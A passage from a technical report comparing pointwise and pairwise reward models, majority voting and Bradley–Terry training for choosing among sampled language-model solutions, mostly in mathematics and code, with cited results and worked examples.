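# Pairwise and pointwise reward models for choosing among language-model solutions, and ranking by Borda count

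## Choosing one answer from many samples

A large language model generates text by randomly sampling each next piece from a probability distribution, so it can produce different solutions to the same problem. Developers use this variation by having the model attempt a problem N times, then choosing one of the N complete solutions, called candidates here. The simplest method is to choose the most common final answer. Another is to have a judge evaluate the candidates, where the judge is a second model or the same model with new instructions. A judge trained for this purpose is usually called a reward model, because the same kind of model supplies the reward when developers train language models by reinforcement learning.

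A pointwise reward model scores each candidate solution separately, and the highest score wins. A pairwise reward model compares two candidates and predicts which is better. A method such as the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule, then combines many of these comparisons into a ranking. Most of the evidence on which type of model chooses better comes from mathematics and programming, where researchers can check whether the chosen solution was right.

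### What repeated sampling buys

The usual measure of what a set of candidates contains is pass@N, also called coverage: the share of problems for which at least one of N candidates is correct. If every attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability p, then all N attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^N, and the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^N .$$

Averaging this over the problems in a benchmark gives pass@N. A model that solves some problem one time in five has an 89% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts. In practice researchers draw a larger pool of n candidates, count the c correct ones, and work out the chance that N candidates picked at random from the pool include a correct one:

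$$1-\binom{n-c}{N}\Big/\binom{n}{N}.$$

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, sampled up to 10,000 candidates per problem. On 128 problems from MATH, a collection of competition questions, the coverage of the small model Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 82.9% with 100 candidates to 98.44% with 10,000. The model therefore solved almost every problem at least once, but using those solutions requires a way to identify which attempts are correct.

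For some tasks, a program can check which samples are correct. A proof checker accepts or rejects a formal proof, and a test suite runs a piece of code, so higher coverage means more solved problems. In the same study, a coding model solved 15.9% of the issues in a benchmark of real GitHub bug reports with one attempt and 56% with 250. The MATH problems had no such checker that a deployed system could use. Brown and colleagues tried majority voting and reward models on them, and the largest improvement from any of these methods over the same hundredfold increase in candidates was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

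Pass@N is an upper bound on the accuracy of any method that returns one of the N candidates, since no such method can solve a problem on which all N are wrong. In mathematics, it also slightly overstates how many problems have a sound solution among the candidates, because a candidate normally counts as correct if its final answer matches the key, even if its reasoning is bad.

### Majority voting and best-of-N

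Majority voting, or self-consistency, needs no judge. It groups the candidates by final answer and returns the answer of the largest group. Despite the name, the winning answer needs more votes than any other answer, but not more than half of them. *Reasoning with Continuous Latent Diffusion* (2026) defines the rule this way, leaving out candidates with no readable final answer and breaking ties at random.

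Voting is a strong baseline. *Funnel of Thoughts* (2026) reports that a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model scored 53.3% with one attempt and 76.7% with a vote over 32 attempts on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, an American school competition. The vote took about five times as long to run.

It fails when the model has a favourite mistake. *TRACE* (2026) has a small example. Suppose a model gives one of three answers to some problem, with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and only the first answer is correct. Ten candidates will typically contain two correct solutions, five that agree on one wrong answer and three that agree on another. The right answer is there, and the vote returns the wrong one. Drawing more candidates makes this worse:

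| Candidates | Chance that a correct one is present | Chance that the vote is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 49% | 16% |
| 5 | 67% | 13% |
| Very many | tends to 100% | tends to 0% |

With more samples, the vote converges on the model's most probable answer, whether or not it is correct. Its accuracy on a benchmark therefore levels off at the share of problems on which that answer is correct. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, call this the modal ceiling. They measured it on a public set of 256 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems, all from a very small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Coverage rose to 88%, but the vote's accuracy levelled off at 45% after about 64 candidates. The winner needs no absolute majority, which matters because the correct answer had more than half of the votes on only 20% of the problems. On the other problems that the vote got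 right, the correct answer won with a minority of the votes because the errors were scattered over many different wrong answers.

Best-of-N samples N candidates and returns the one that a judge ranks first, instead of counting votes. Its accuracy depends on the judge. A perfect judge would reach pass@N, while a judge whose scores only tracked how common an answer is would do no better than voting, as Bay and Yearick note. Best-of-N also works for programs and proofs, where voting fails because two correct solutions rarely match word for word. *V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a programming problem on which one candidate in 16 was correct, and only a judge could have found it.

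Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, tested stronger models on 150 problems from recent mathematics contests, including the 2026 AIME. They drew 16 candidates per problem from each of three open reasoning models. The majority vote was right in 78.4% of cases and a correct answer was present in 87.7%, so a perfect judge would have gained about nine points. That is far less than the 43 points in Bay and Yearick's data, though the models, the problems and the number of candidates all differ. When the vote was wrong, the correct answer was among the candidates only 43% of the time (95% interval 32% to 56%).

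A real judge can also lower accuracy. Each time it overrules the vote, it may replace a wrong answer with a right one, which Ma and Zhang call a rescue, or a right answer with a wrong one, which they call a regression. The net change in accuracy is the number of rescues minus regressions, divided by the number of cases. The vote is already right on nearly four problems in five, so a judge has many more chances to do harm than to help, and it needs to be accurate when it disagrees with the vote, not just on average.

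### What each judge takes in and gives back

A pointwise judge computes a score r(x, y) from the problem x and one candidate y. A pairwise judge takes x and two candidates, y₁ and y₂, and returns either the better one or a probability that y₁ is better. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) uses the first definition.

Both pointwise and pairwise reward models can give their output directly, as a number from the last layer of a network, or at the end of a written evaluation. With the pointwise prompt in *PaTaRM* (2025), for instance, the model writes a short explanation and then a mark from 1 to 10. With a well-known pairwise prompt, reproduced in Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the model compares the two answers and then writes one of three letters, which stand for the first answer, the second answer and a tie.

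How many candidates a judge reads is separate from what it outputs, and authors differ on where to draw the line between pairwise and pointwise judges. The judge that Singh and colleagues built reads two candidates and scores each from 1 to 10. It is still pairwise, because a candidate's score can change with the other candidate in the pair. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies the word "pointwise" to a judge that can read several responses at once, as long as it gives each its own score. This report uses "pointwise" only for a judge that reads a single candidate, so that its score for a solution cannot depend on the other candidates.

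### Training on pairs and judging pairs

"Pairwise" is even more confusing when it describes the training data, because the most common kind of reward model learns from pairs but scores one response at a time. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, is the standard example. People ranked four to nine responses to the same prompt, and each ranking supplied all the pairs it contained, up to 36. The reward model trained on those pairs takes a prompt and one response, and outputs one number. During training, it scores the two responses in a pair separately, and the training procedure then compares the scores. After training, it scores each response on its own. By the definitions above, this is a pointwise reward model, although papers often classify it as pairwise.

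Conversely, a pairwise judge can be trained on labels for single solutions. Singh and colleagues trained a version of their pairwise judge this way on programming problems, without any preference data. They used a test suite to determine whether each candidate was correct, and rewarded the judge for each candidate whose score was close to that result. A language model that is only prompted to compare two answers is also a pairwise judge, but it has no dedicated training on either kind of label.

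Work on reasoning also often refers to outcome and process reward models. An outcome reward model estimates the probability that a solution ends in the correct answer, and is trained on solutions individually labelled right or wrong. A process reward model scores each step of a solution. Lambert cautions that a model trained to compare correct and incorrect solutions to the same problem is still an ordinary preference-trained reward model, not an outcome reward model, even though the preference labels are based on correctness.

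### The Bradley–Terry model and its missing zero

To learn scores from comparisons, developers need a rule that connects the two. Nearly always they use the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952; Ernst Zermelo had studied a similar one in 1929, as *Nonparametric Estimation in the Dynamic Bradley-Terry Model* (2020) recalls. Statisticians have long used it to rank sports teams from the results of their matches. Each candidate i has a hidden strength r_i, and the probability that i beats j is

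$$P(i \succ j)=\frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i}+e^{r_j}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}} .$$

Dividing the numerator and denominator by e^{r_i} gives the second form. Equal strengths give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%.

In a reward model a neural network computes the strength from the text, as r(x, y). Training takes a pair in which one response, y_c, was chosen over another, y_r, and adjusts the network to reduce

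$$-\log P(y_c \succ y_r),$$

the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the observed choice. If the network scores the chosen response one point above the rejected one, this loss is 0.31; if it has them the wrong way round by one point, the loss is 1.31.

The formula depends only on the difference r_i − r_j, so adding the same constant c to every strength leaves every predicted probability unchanged. Comparison data therefore cannot determine c, and statisticians fix it by convention. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) recommends making the strengths sum to zero. The InstructGPT team shifted its reward model so that answers written by its human labellers scored zero on average.

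When there are many problems and every training pair consists of two solutions to the same problem, a different constant, c(x), can be added to the scores for each problem without changing the loss. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) includes this free term for each prompt in its theorem on learned rewards. Suppose a reward model gives two solutions to problem A the scores 4 and 3, and two solutions to problem B the scores −1 and −2. For both problems, it predicts that the first solution beats the second with probability 73%. Training never compares solutions to A with solutions to B, so the higher scores for A are not evidence that its solutions are better. A rule that accepted any solution with a score above zero would accept both solutions to A and neither solution to B, for no good reason. In practice one network scores all problems,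 so the constants are unlikely to differ wildly, but the loss does not push them towards a common value.

None of this is a problem for best-of-N, which only compares candidates for the same problem. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment*, go further and argue that any score that puts the responses in the right order is enough for choosing one, whatever the gaps between them. They also question the practice of comparing only responses to the same prompt. Comparisons across prompts would determine the separate constants relative to one another.

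Bradley–Terry strengths have no fixed zero, because adding the same constant to all of them leaves every prediction unchanged. Singh and colleagues cite this as a reason why judges score badly when they grade solutions in isolation, but their claim that the strengths are identifiable only "up to monotonic transformations" is too loose. Doubling all strengths preserves their order but turns a 73% prediction into an 88% one, so comparison data can rule it out. The argument also does not apply to the pointwise judge in their own experiments, a language model prompted for a mark from 1 to 10, because its scale did not come from a Bradley–Terry fit. That judge may well be badly calibrated, but this has to be measured. The same is true of an outcome reward model, whose output is supposed to be a probability of being correct, so one can check whether 0.9 means the same thing on every problem.

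## The case for scoring each answer separately

Some advantages of pointwise judging do not depend on how well the scores are calibrated. Ranking N candidates takes only N calls to the judge, while comparing every pair takes N(N − 1)/2. For 32 candidates, that is 32 calls against 496, and for 128 candidates, 128 against 8,128. A sorting procedure needs only about N log N comparisons, but *PaTaRM* still describes pairwise judges that write out their verdicts as impractical for best-of-128 or during reinforcement learning. Pointwise calls can also all run at the same time, whereas a knockout tournament has to finish one round before it starts the next.

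Pointwise scores also cannot form a cycle, because if A scores above B and B above C, then A scores above C. Ties and mistakes are still possible. Each candidate's score does not depend on the other candidates, so a developer can score each one as soon as the model has written it and stop sampling once a score is high enough. The prompt contains only one candidate, so presentation order cannot bias the judge.

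A pairwise judge that sees two wrong solutions can only say which is better, or that they are equally good. A pointwise judge can reject both. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) models a judge that accepts a correct candidate with probability τ and a wrong one with probability f. Suppose the system returns a random accepted candidate, and abstains if there is none. If a share p of the candidates is correct, the judge accepts any given candidate with probability a = pτ + (1 − p)f, and the chance of returning a correct one is

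$$\left[1-(1-a)^N\right]\cdot\frac{p\,\tau}{a}.$$

The first factor is the chance that the judge accepts at least one candidate, and the second is the share of accepted candidates that are correct. In the earlier example, one candidate in five is correct and voting converges on a wrong answer. A judge with τ = 0.9 and f = 0.1 would return a correct solution 66% of the time with ten candidates, and 69% of the time with an unlimited number. On a harder problem, where one candidate in twenty is correct, the limit drops to 32% because most accepted candidates are wrong.

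Rejecting every candidate requires a threshold that means the same thing on every problem. Bradley–Terry scores do not provide such a threshold because they have no fixed zero. A prompted judge's threshold depends on the prompt. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) gave one model 204 proofs from recent competitions to judge. With a general prompt, the model accepted nearly every correct proof, but only 18% of the proofs it accepted were correct. With a stricter prompt, 58% of the proofs it accepted were correct, but it missed 13% of the correct proofs.

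Pointwise scores also suit reinforcement learning, which needs a numerical reward for each response. Developers can use a pointwise score directly, but they must first convert pairwise verdicts into numbers. *PaTaRM* argues that this conversion adds errors and makes training less stable.

### Outcome, process and generative judges

*Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (Montgomery, Tan and colleagues, 2025) traces best-of-N to a 2005 paper by Charniak and Johnson and a 2021 paper by Karl Cobbe and colleagues. Cobbe's team used an outcome verifier. A program can easily label the verifier's training solutions by checking their final answers, but it will also mark a solution as correct when bad reasoning happens to reach the right answer.

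Mahdavi and colleagues name PRM800K, a dataset of step-level labels from Hunter Lightman and colleagues (2023), as pioneering work on process reward models. Such a model needs a rule for combining its step scores into one score for the solution. The strictest rule accepts a solution only if every step passes, which makes long correct solutions more likely to be rejected. If a judge wrongly rejects 2% of correct steps, independently, a correct 30-step proof passes only 55% of the time. Mahdavi and colleagues tried this rule with a prompted judge. The proofs it accepted were more often correct, but it rejected so many correct ones that its overall accuracy fell.

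Many judges compute their score with a scalar head, a small network that replaces the layer a language model uses to choose its next word. This takes one pass over the text. A generative verifier keeps the language model intact. *GenSelect* (2025) describes a common version, in which developers ask the model whether a solution is correct and use the probability of the word "Yes" as the score. The model can also write out its reasoning before it answers, which takes much more compute.

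A generative verifier computes a probability for each possible mark, but this information is lost when it writes down a single mark. Suppose it is 90% likely to give one candidate 5 out of 5 and 60% likely to give another 5, and would otherwise give 4. The most likely mark for both is 5, but the expected marks are 4.9 and 4.6. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses expected marks to break such ties. In one test, a model graded a correct and an incorrect attempt at the same programming task 100 times. Ordinary marks out of 5 put the correct attempt ahead 12 times and tied 88 times. Expected marks on the same scale put it ahead 69 times and behind 31 times, and a 20-point scale raised the 69 to 77. Breaking the ties in the ordinary marks by coin toss would have put the correct attempt ahead about 56 times, so expected marks on the same scale improved on that by only about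 13.

Their prompt shows both attempts together, so the judge is pairwise by the definition used here. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) adapts the method to score one candidate at a time. Its judge uses a 20-letter scale to grade each solution separately on its understanding of the problem, the validity of its reasoning and the support for its conclusion. A finer scale is one way to address score saturation, which Singh and colleagues saw when their pointwise judge gave most candidates top marks.

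Written proofs have no final answer for a program to check, so a judge has to assess the whole argument. For *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) had mathematicians mark proofs 1 if they were complete and rigorous, 0.5 if they had minor errors and 0 if they had a fatal flaw. They then used reinforcement learning to train a verifier that lists the problems in a proof and gives it a mark s′. Its reward was 1 − |s′ − s|, where s is the experts' mark. The verifier could earn the full reward by giving a flawed proof the right mark, even if it invented the flaw, so the team trained another model to check whether the listed problems were real and included its rating in the reward. The average rating of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its marks stayed as accurate. The verifier's marks then served as the reward for training a model to write proofs. *ProofVerifier*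 (2026) also trains a judge of single proofs by reinforcement learning, but with a simple right-or-wrong reward.

### Averaging repeated scores

A judge that samples its reasoning can give the same candidate a different score each time. Averaging K independent scores divides the variance by K. Mahdavi and colleagues found that a judge chose better proofs as they increased the number of judgements per proof to 32, with no further gains beyond that. On coding tasks, Kwok and colleagues ordered 74.7% of pairs correctly with one evaluation and 77.5% with 16.

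Averaging does not remove mistakes that the judge makes consistently. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* assigns each candidate a probability q of passing a single reading. With enough readings, a majority vote accepts every candidate with q above one half and rejects every candidate with q below it, so it rejects a wrong proof with q = 0.3 but accepts one with q = 0.7. Mahdavi and colleagues found such errors when they gave GPT-5 48 proofs of two hard olympiad problems, all with critical mistakes. It accepted seven, and a majority vote over five readings did not fix the problem.

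Scoring each answer repeatedly can also take as many calls as comparing answers in pairs, or more. In their largest experiments, Shao and colleagues started with 64 proofs of each problem and had the verifier read each one 64 times, which takes 4,096 calls. A round robin among 64 proofs takes 2,016 comparisons. Each comparison covers two proofs, so the judge would read about as much text as the verifier.

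### What a scorer learns from pairs

Most scalar judges learn from pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss, but they have far less data per item than traditional applications of the Bradley–Terry model. Sun and colleagues give the example of a chatbot leaderboard on which 130 models met in more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 each. In reward-model training, a response typically appears in one comparison. That is too little data to estimate a separate strength for each response, so the network has to infer strengths from features that responses share. Sun and colleagues prove that, under certain smoothness conditions, the network's error shrinks as the number of comparisons grows.

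Best-of-N only requires ranking the responses correctly, so a simpler alternative to the Bradley–Terry loss has been proposed. This method labels every chosen response 1 and every rejected response 0, ignores the pairings, and trains an ordinary classifier. The classifier estimates how likely a response is to win in general, instead of against a particular opponent.

Sun and colleagues compared classifiers with Bradley–Terry models in over 12,000 training runs on data about helpful and harmless dialogue, with an existing reward model in place of human annotators. Each trained scorer picked one of 500 candidates. The classifiers generally picked better ones, and their advantage grew as the labels got noisier, but Bradley–Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. Labels may well be that accurate in mathematics with checkable answers, although the study did not test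 this. Training on comparisons between responses to different prompts also helped, mainly when the responses to a single prompt were too similar.

The argument about order applies to picking the highest-scoring candidate. A method that adds up the scores of several candidates also depends on the gaps between those scores, so two judges that rank the candidates in the same order can still lead to different answers.

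The way developers build the pairs affects these gaps. They often sample N responses, have a person or a model pick the best one, and pair it with a rejected response. Pukdee and colleagues worked out what the Bradley–Terry loss learns if the rejected response is an independent sample from the same model. The learned score is

$$r(x,y)=\log\frac{P_{\text{best-of-}N}(y\mid x)}{P_{\text{single}}(y\mid x)}+c(x),$$

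which measures how much more often y comes out as the best of N than as a single sample. Let F be the share of the model's responses to this problem that are no better than y. If no single response is very common, the formula is close to (N − 1) log F plus a constant. The score rises with F, so it preserves the true order. The gaps depend on N. For a response at the 90th percentile and one at the median, the learned scores predict that the better one wins 64% of the time if N is 2, and 98% of the time if N is 8.

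F is a solution's position among one model's attempts at one problem. Apart from the constant, a solution that beats 90% of the attempts gets the same score whether nearly all of them are right or nearly all are wrong.

In practice the rejected response usually comes from the same N samples, so the formula is only approximate, though it becomes more accurate as N grows. A larger N also widens the gaps, which makes the order easier to learn, but it concentrates the comparisons on the very best responses and leaves the middling ones uncompared. In a synthetic test with 131,072 pairs, N = 2 beat N = 8 by up to ten points, but with few pairs the larger N did better. On real chat prompts, 8,192 pairs with N = 2 gave the same accuracy as 2,048 pairs with N = 16 and needed half as many generated responses.

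### Written scores from pairs: PaTaRM

A scalar head gives no reasons for its score, and training a judge to write reasons and a mark has usually required expensive absolute ratings. *PaTaRM* trains such a judge on pairs. The judge grades the chosen and the rejected response separately, several times each, using fixed criteria and others that it writes for the task. A grading of the chosen response earns a reward only if its mark is above the rejected response's average, and gradings of the rejected response must likewise fall below the chosen one's average. The reward is 1.2 for a margin of up to two points and 1.4 for a larger one. When the reward was the same for every positive margin, the performance of the 8-billion-parameter version collapsed late in training. As with Bradley–Terry, only differences between two responses count, so if the marks have a fixed meaning, it has to come from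 the criteria and the model's earlier training.

The best-of-8 test compared PaTaRM with Bradley–Terry scalar judges built from the same base models and training data. These are the results when the judges chose among eight responses from a small model, Qwen3-4B:

| Judge | AlpacaEval (% wins) | MT-Bench (out of 10) | InfoBench (%) | IFEval, by prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 14.21 | 7.04 | 84.06 | 66.54 |
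| Bradley–Terry, 8B | 14.66 | 7.06 | 84.20 | 76.52 |
| PaTaRM, 8B | 19.99 | 7.58 | 87.05 | 78.56 |
| Bradley–Terry, 14B | 15.65 | 7.72 | 85.80 | 75.42 |
| PaTaRM, 14B | 20.30 | 7.59 | 87.83 | 78.56 |

With responses from the stronger GPT-4o-mini, the differences were mostly below one point, and the 8B scalar judge did better on one measure. All of these benchmarks test chat or instruction-following. Both judges are pointwise, so the table shows the value of written grading, which also takes more compute, but doesn't test pairwise judging.

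*PaTaRM* includes mathematics in its reinforcement learning experiments. Training the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-8B with PaTaRM's marks as the reward raised its score on MATH-500 from 90.0% to 95.2%, while a rule-based reward raised it to 95.0%. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the model scored 94.3% with PaTaRM's marks and 90.6% with the rule-based reward.

### Best-of-N results in mathematics

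Montgomery and colleagues tested a cheap pointwise judge on competition problems. They gave a 1.5-billion-parameter model a scalar head and trained it with the Bradley–Terry loss to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. It then chose among 32 candidates from a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model:

| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 67.0% | 51.9% |
| Majority vote | 83.4% | 66.6% |
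| Best-of-32 | 79.1% | 60.8% |
| Weighted vote | 85.6% | 68.8% |
| Pessimistic verification | 85.5% | 69.1% |

The judge alone did worse than counting answers. The highest-scoring candidate may be a wrong solution that the judge overrates, and each extra candidate adds another chance of this. *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) measured a related effect on general chat requests with older models. One scalar judge put 78% of pairs in the right order but ranked the best response above all the listed alternatives only 63% of the time.

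The judge became useful when Montgomery and colleagues combined it with the vote. The weighted vote adds up the scores of all candidates that share a final answer, while pessimistic verification averages those scores and subtracts a penalty that is larger for rarer answers. Scoring the 32 candidates added only 2% to the computation needed to generate them. Heimdall, a generative verifier built on the 32-billion-parameter model, needed over 50% more computation to check the candidates once than the model had needed to write them. When both methods used the same total computation, the scalar judge with voting was more accurate up to slightly more than the amount needed to generate 32 candidates. Heimdall was more accurate beyond that point.

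Mahdavi and colleagues used a much stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, which also wrote the candidates. The judge picked finalists through a knockout tournament of pairwise comparisons, then scored each finalist several times, and the one with the highest average was returned. This method got every 2025 AIME problem right in all eight runs. However, it combines pairwise and pointwise selection, and neither was consistently better when the researchers compared them directly.

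Shao and colleagues used pointwise scores throughout. For each problem, their system kept the 64 proofs with the highest average marks, rewrote them using the verifier's criticisms, and repeated this up to 16 times or until a proof passed all 64 readings. Human experts then graded the top proofs. The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition on which the best human score was 90. Because the system also rewrote the proofs, it is hard to tell how much selection alone contributed. In a smaller test on 31 olympiad-level problems, the team ran 32 separate attempts per problem and picked the proof the model itself had marked highest. These proofs scored well above the average attempt, but the team's own verifier did the grading.

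## The case for comparing answers in pairs

The most common argument for pairwise judging is that pointwise scores vary between problems, so a sound solution may earn 7 out of 10 on one problem and 9 on another. *LLaMA-Berry* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives this variation in scoring standards as a reason for building a pairwise reward model for mathematics, and Singh and colleagues similarly point to the missing common scale. Advocates also argue that scores bunch together at the top, that comparing two solutions side by side exposes errors in each, and that people find relative judgements easier than absolute ones. For best-of-N, the argument about variation between problems is the weakest of these.

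### Drift between problems

Suppose that a judge gives candidate y on problem x the score

$$s(x,y)=b(x)+q(x,y)+e(x,y),$$

where b(x) is how generously the judge marks that problem, q(x, y) is the candidate's quality and e(x, y) is a random error. All candidates for the same problem share the same b(x), so it cannot change which of them comes first. If three solutions deserve 5, 6 and 8 and the judge adds two points to each, the third still wins. Stretching the scale on some problems would not matter either, since best-of-N depends only on the order of the scores.

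Variability in scores can lead to the wrong winner when it affects candidates for the same problem differently, as random error does. If one candidate is a point better than another and each score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one point, the worse candidate scores higher 24% of the time. A pointwise judge scores each candidate in a separate call, so any change in its strictness between calls adds to this error. A pairwise judge reads both candidates in the same call, so any strictness or leniency that applies to both cancels out.

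Drift can also erase differences between solutions by pushing their scores to the top of the scale. If a judge adds two points to solutions that deserve 8 and 9 but cannot go above 10, both get 10. Drift can harm training too, because a reward model that learns from absolute marks on many problems has to fit b(x) as well as q(x, y), and may get q(x, y) wrong as a result.

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, with four responses to each from variants of Meta's Llama models. GPT-5 scored each response from 0 to 100. Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in its scores, and none of that could affect a choice between responses to the same prompt.

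GPT-5 still chose badly, closing only 21% of the gap in quality between picking at random and always picking the best response, as judged by the dataset's reference scores. Drift made this harder to notice. Over all responses, GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, largely because both were low on the same prompts, but within a prompt the correlation was only 0.27. Landesberg also recalibrated the scores of five judges with increasing functions. This raised the overall correlation by about 23% on average but left the quality of the choices almost unchanged, so a common scale would not have fixed these judges.

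In mathematics, less of the variation is shared by all the answers to a problem. Across 512 MATH problems with 32 solutions each, differences between problems accounted for 30% of the variance in the right-or-wrong labels, compared with 81% of the variance in the chat reference scores. The judge's correlation with the labels was 0.38 overall and 0.30 within problems, and its choices closed about 30% of the gap.

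### Scores that tie at the top

Score saturation is a better argument, because it destroys information about candidates for the same problem. In Landesberg's benchmark, GPT-5 could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values. As a result, 67% of pairs tied, and on 99% of prompts at least two responses shared the top score. If four responses have qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68 and all get the same score, choosing among them at random gives an average quality of 0.74 instead of 0.90.

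Judges of code show the same problem. In *CodeJudgeBench* (2025), about half of the pointwise judgements on a scale from 1 to 5 ended in ties. One judge, DeepCoder-14B, scored the correct program higher in 27% of cases, lower in 17% and the same in 56%. Breaking those ties at random would bring its accuracy to 55%, only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing.

A tie could mean that the judge cannot tell the two answers apart, or that its scale is too coarse to record the difference. Landesberg tested this by having GPT-5 evaluate 7,000 pairs of responses both ways:

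| Result | Separate scores | Direct comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Ties | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Correct when not tied | 75.2% | 81.1% |
| Correct, with each tie counted as half | 60.5% | 80.6% |
| Share of the random-to-best gap closed | 21.1% | 61.2% |

The sample included 500 easy pairs with one deliberately unhelpful response, which raises the overall figures. The more telling result is that GPT-5 could often pick the better of two responses that it had scored equally when rating them separately. There were 3,662 such pairs whose reference scores differed. When GPT-5 compared these responses directly, it gave a verdict on 97.9% of the pairs and was right 78.5% of the time. Its accuracy ranged from 66.3% on pairs with small quality differences to 94.1% on pairs with large ones.

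Averaging repeated scores also breaks ties. On 500 prompts, averaging five scores per response cut the share with a tie for first place from 99% to 29%, but accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%. Most of the newly separated scores evidently added little information. Rescoring only the top two responses, and only when they were close, reached 51.0% with an average of 7.7 calls per prompt instead of 20.

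The gain from comparison did not reliably extend to larger sets of candidates. Landesberg tested two ways of judging four responses: a full round robin, which takes six comparisons, and scoring each response separately. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge on 100 prompts, the round robin closed 12.3% of the gap and separate scoring closed 26.2%. With GPT-5 on 40 prompts, the round robin closed 68.6% and separate scoring closed 79.8%. The round robins also used more than twice as many tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

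These samples are small, and GPT-5's separate scores did far better on them than on the main benchmark, where they closed 21% of the gap. The two tests are therefore not closely comparable. A larger analysis of 3,741 prompts had the opposite result, with comparisons closing 51.3% of the gap and separate scores 20.7%, but almost none of those prompts had all six comparisons. Landesberg's data show that GPT-5 can separate tied answers when it compares them, but not whether this improves a choice among four.

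### Errors where two solutions diverge

A judge comparing two solutions can start where they first differ, while a judge reading one long solution has to check every step. Suppose two solutions to a counting problem agree for five lines, and then one divides by two to remove double counting while the other does not. They cannot both be right, and the judge only has to check whether the earlier lines counted each case twice.

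Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025) argue in *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* that comparing candidate solutions helps because the places where they disagree are likely locations of errors. They cite earlier work by Gladys Tyen and colleagues, which found that language models often miss errors when asked to look for them but do much better when told where the error is.

How much a comparison helps in finding mistakes depends on the pair. If both solutions make the same mistake, they do not differ at that step, so comparing them does not expose it. If they use unrelated methods, they differ from the first line, so the point where they diverge does not help locate a mistake.

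Zhao and colleagues use comparison only to break near-ties. Their system samples 200 solutions from a model, and the same model repeatedly marks each one correct or incorrect. If several solutions have an average mark within 0.05 of the highest, the model compares each pair of them several times, and the system returns the one that wins the most match-ups. With Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, the system solved 8 of 15 AIME problems and 467 of 500 MATH problems, while majority voting over 200 solutions solved 4 and 460.

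Zhao and colleagues left the comparisons out of their scaling experiments to save computation, and they warn that this significantly understates the full system's performance on MATH. Comparison therefore appears to matter on that benchmark. On one AIME problem, however, checking each solution separately was enough. Of the 200 solutions, 124 gave the answer 1 and only one gave the correct answer, 601. That solution had an average mark of 0.98, while the highest mark for any wrong answer was 0.76, a gap much too wide for a tie-break.

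### Relative judgement in people

The idea that comparison is easier than scoring is much older than language models. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone published the law of comparative judgement, a way to build a numerical scale from comparisons alone. It assumes that each item produces an impression that varies randomly around a mean μ. In the simplest case, all impressions vary independently with the same standard deviation σ, and the probability that a person ranks item i above item j is

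$$P(i\succ j)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_i-\mu_j}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The Bradley–Terry model has the same structure but uses a logistic curve.

Thurstone's law provides a way to build a scale without asking anyone for a number, but it does not imply that comparisons are more accurate than scores. In the simplest case, comparing two items is equivalent to scoring each one separately, with the same amount of random error, and picking the higher score. The general version allows the errors in the two impressions to be correlated. Comparison can then be more accurate, because errors common to both cancel. In the earlier example of two candidates one point apart, a correlation of 0.5 between the errors would reduce the chance of a wrong ranking from 24% to 16%.

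In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues used human comparisons to train reward models for Atari games and simulated robots. Singh and colleagues cite them for the observation that people find it much easier to give relative scores than absolute ones. That is a good reason to collect comparisons when people have to supply the labels, but a weaker one in mathematics, where a program can often supply them. When a language model is the judge, the fact that people find comparisons easier only suggests that the model will too, and tests such as Landesberg's are more direct evidence.

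### Training on differences

Developers can train on the differences between marks even when every solution in a training set has its own numerical mark. According to *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), training on pairs improved mathematical reasoning in an earlier system called rStar-Math, but neither pairs nor absolute scores were consistently better in Christiano's earlier Atari experiments. The paper works out when each method should perform better.

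Their theory concerns only the training loss. Both losses they study produce pointwise reward models, which still score one solution at a time when used, so the results are not evidence that showing a judge two solutions at once helps.

Lee and colleagues split the true reward into a part that depends on the answer and a nuisance that depends only on the problem:

$$r^*(x,y)=f^*(x,y)+b^*(x).$$

Suppose there are n problems with m marked answers each, and r_ij is the mark for answer y_ij to problem x_i. The pointwise method, value regression (VR), fits a scorer f to the marks themselves by minimising

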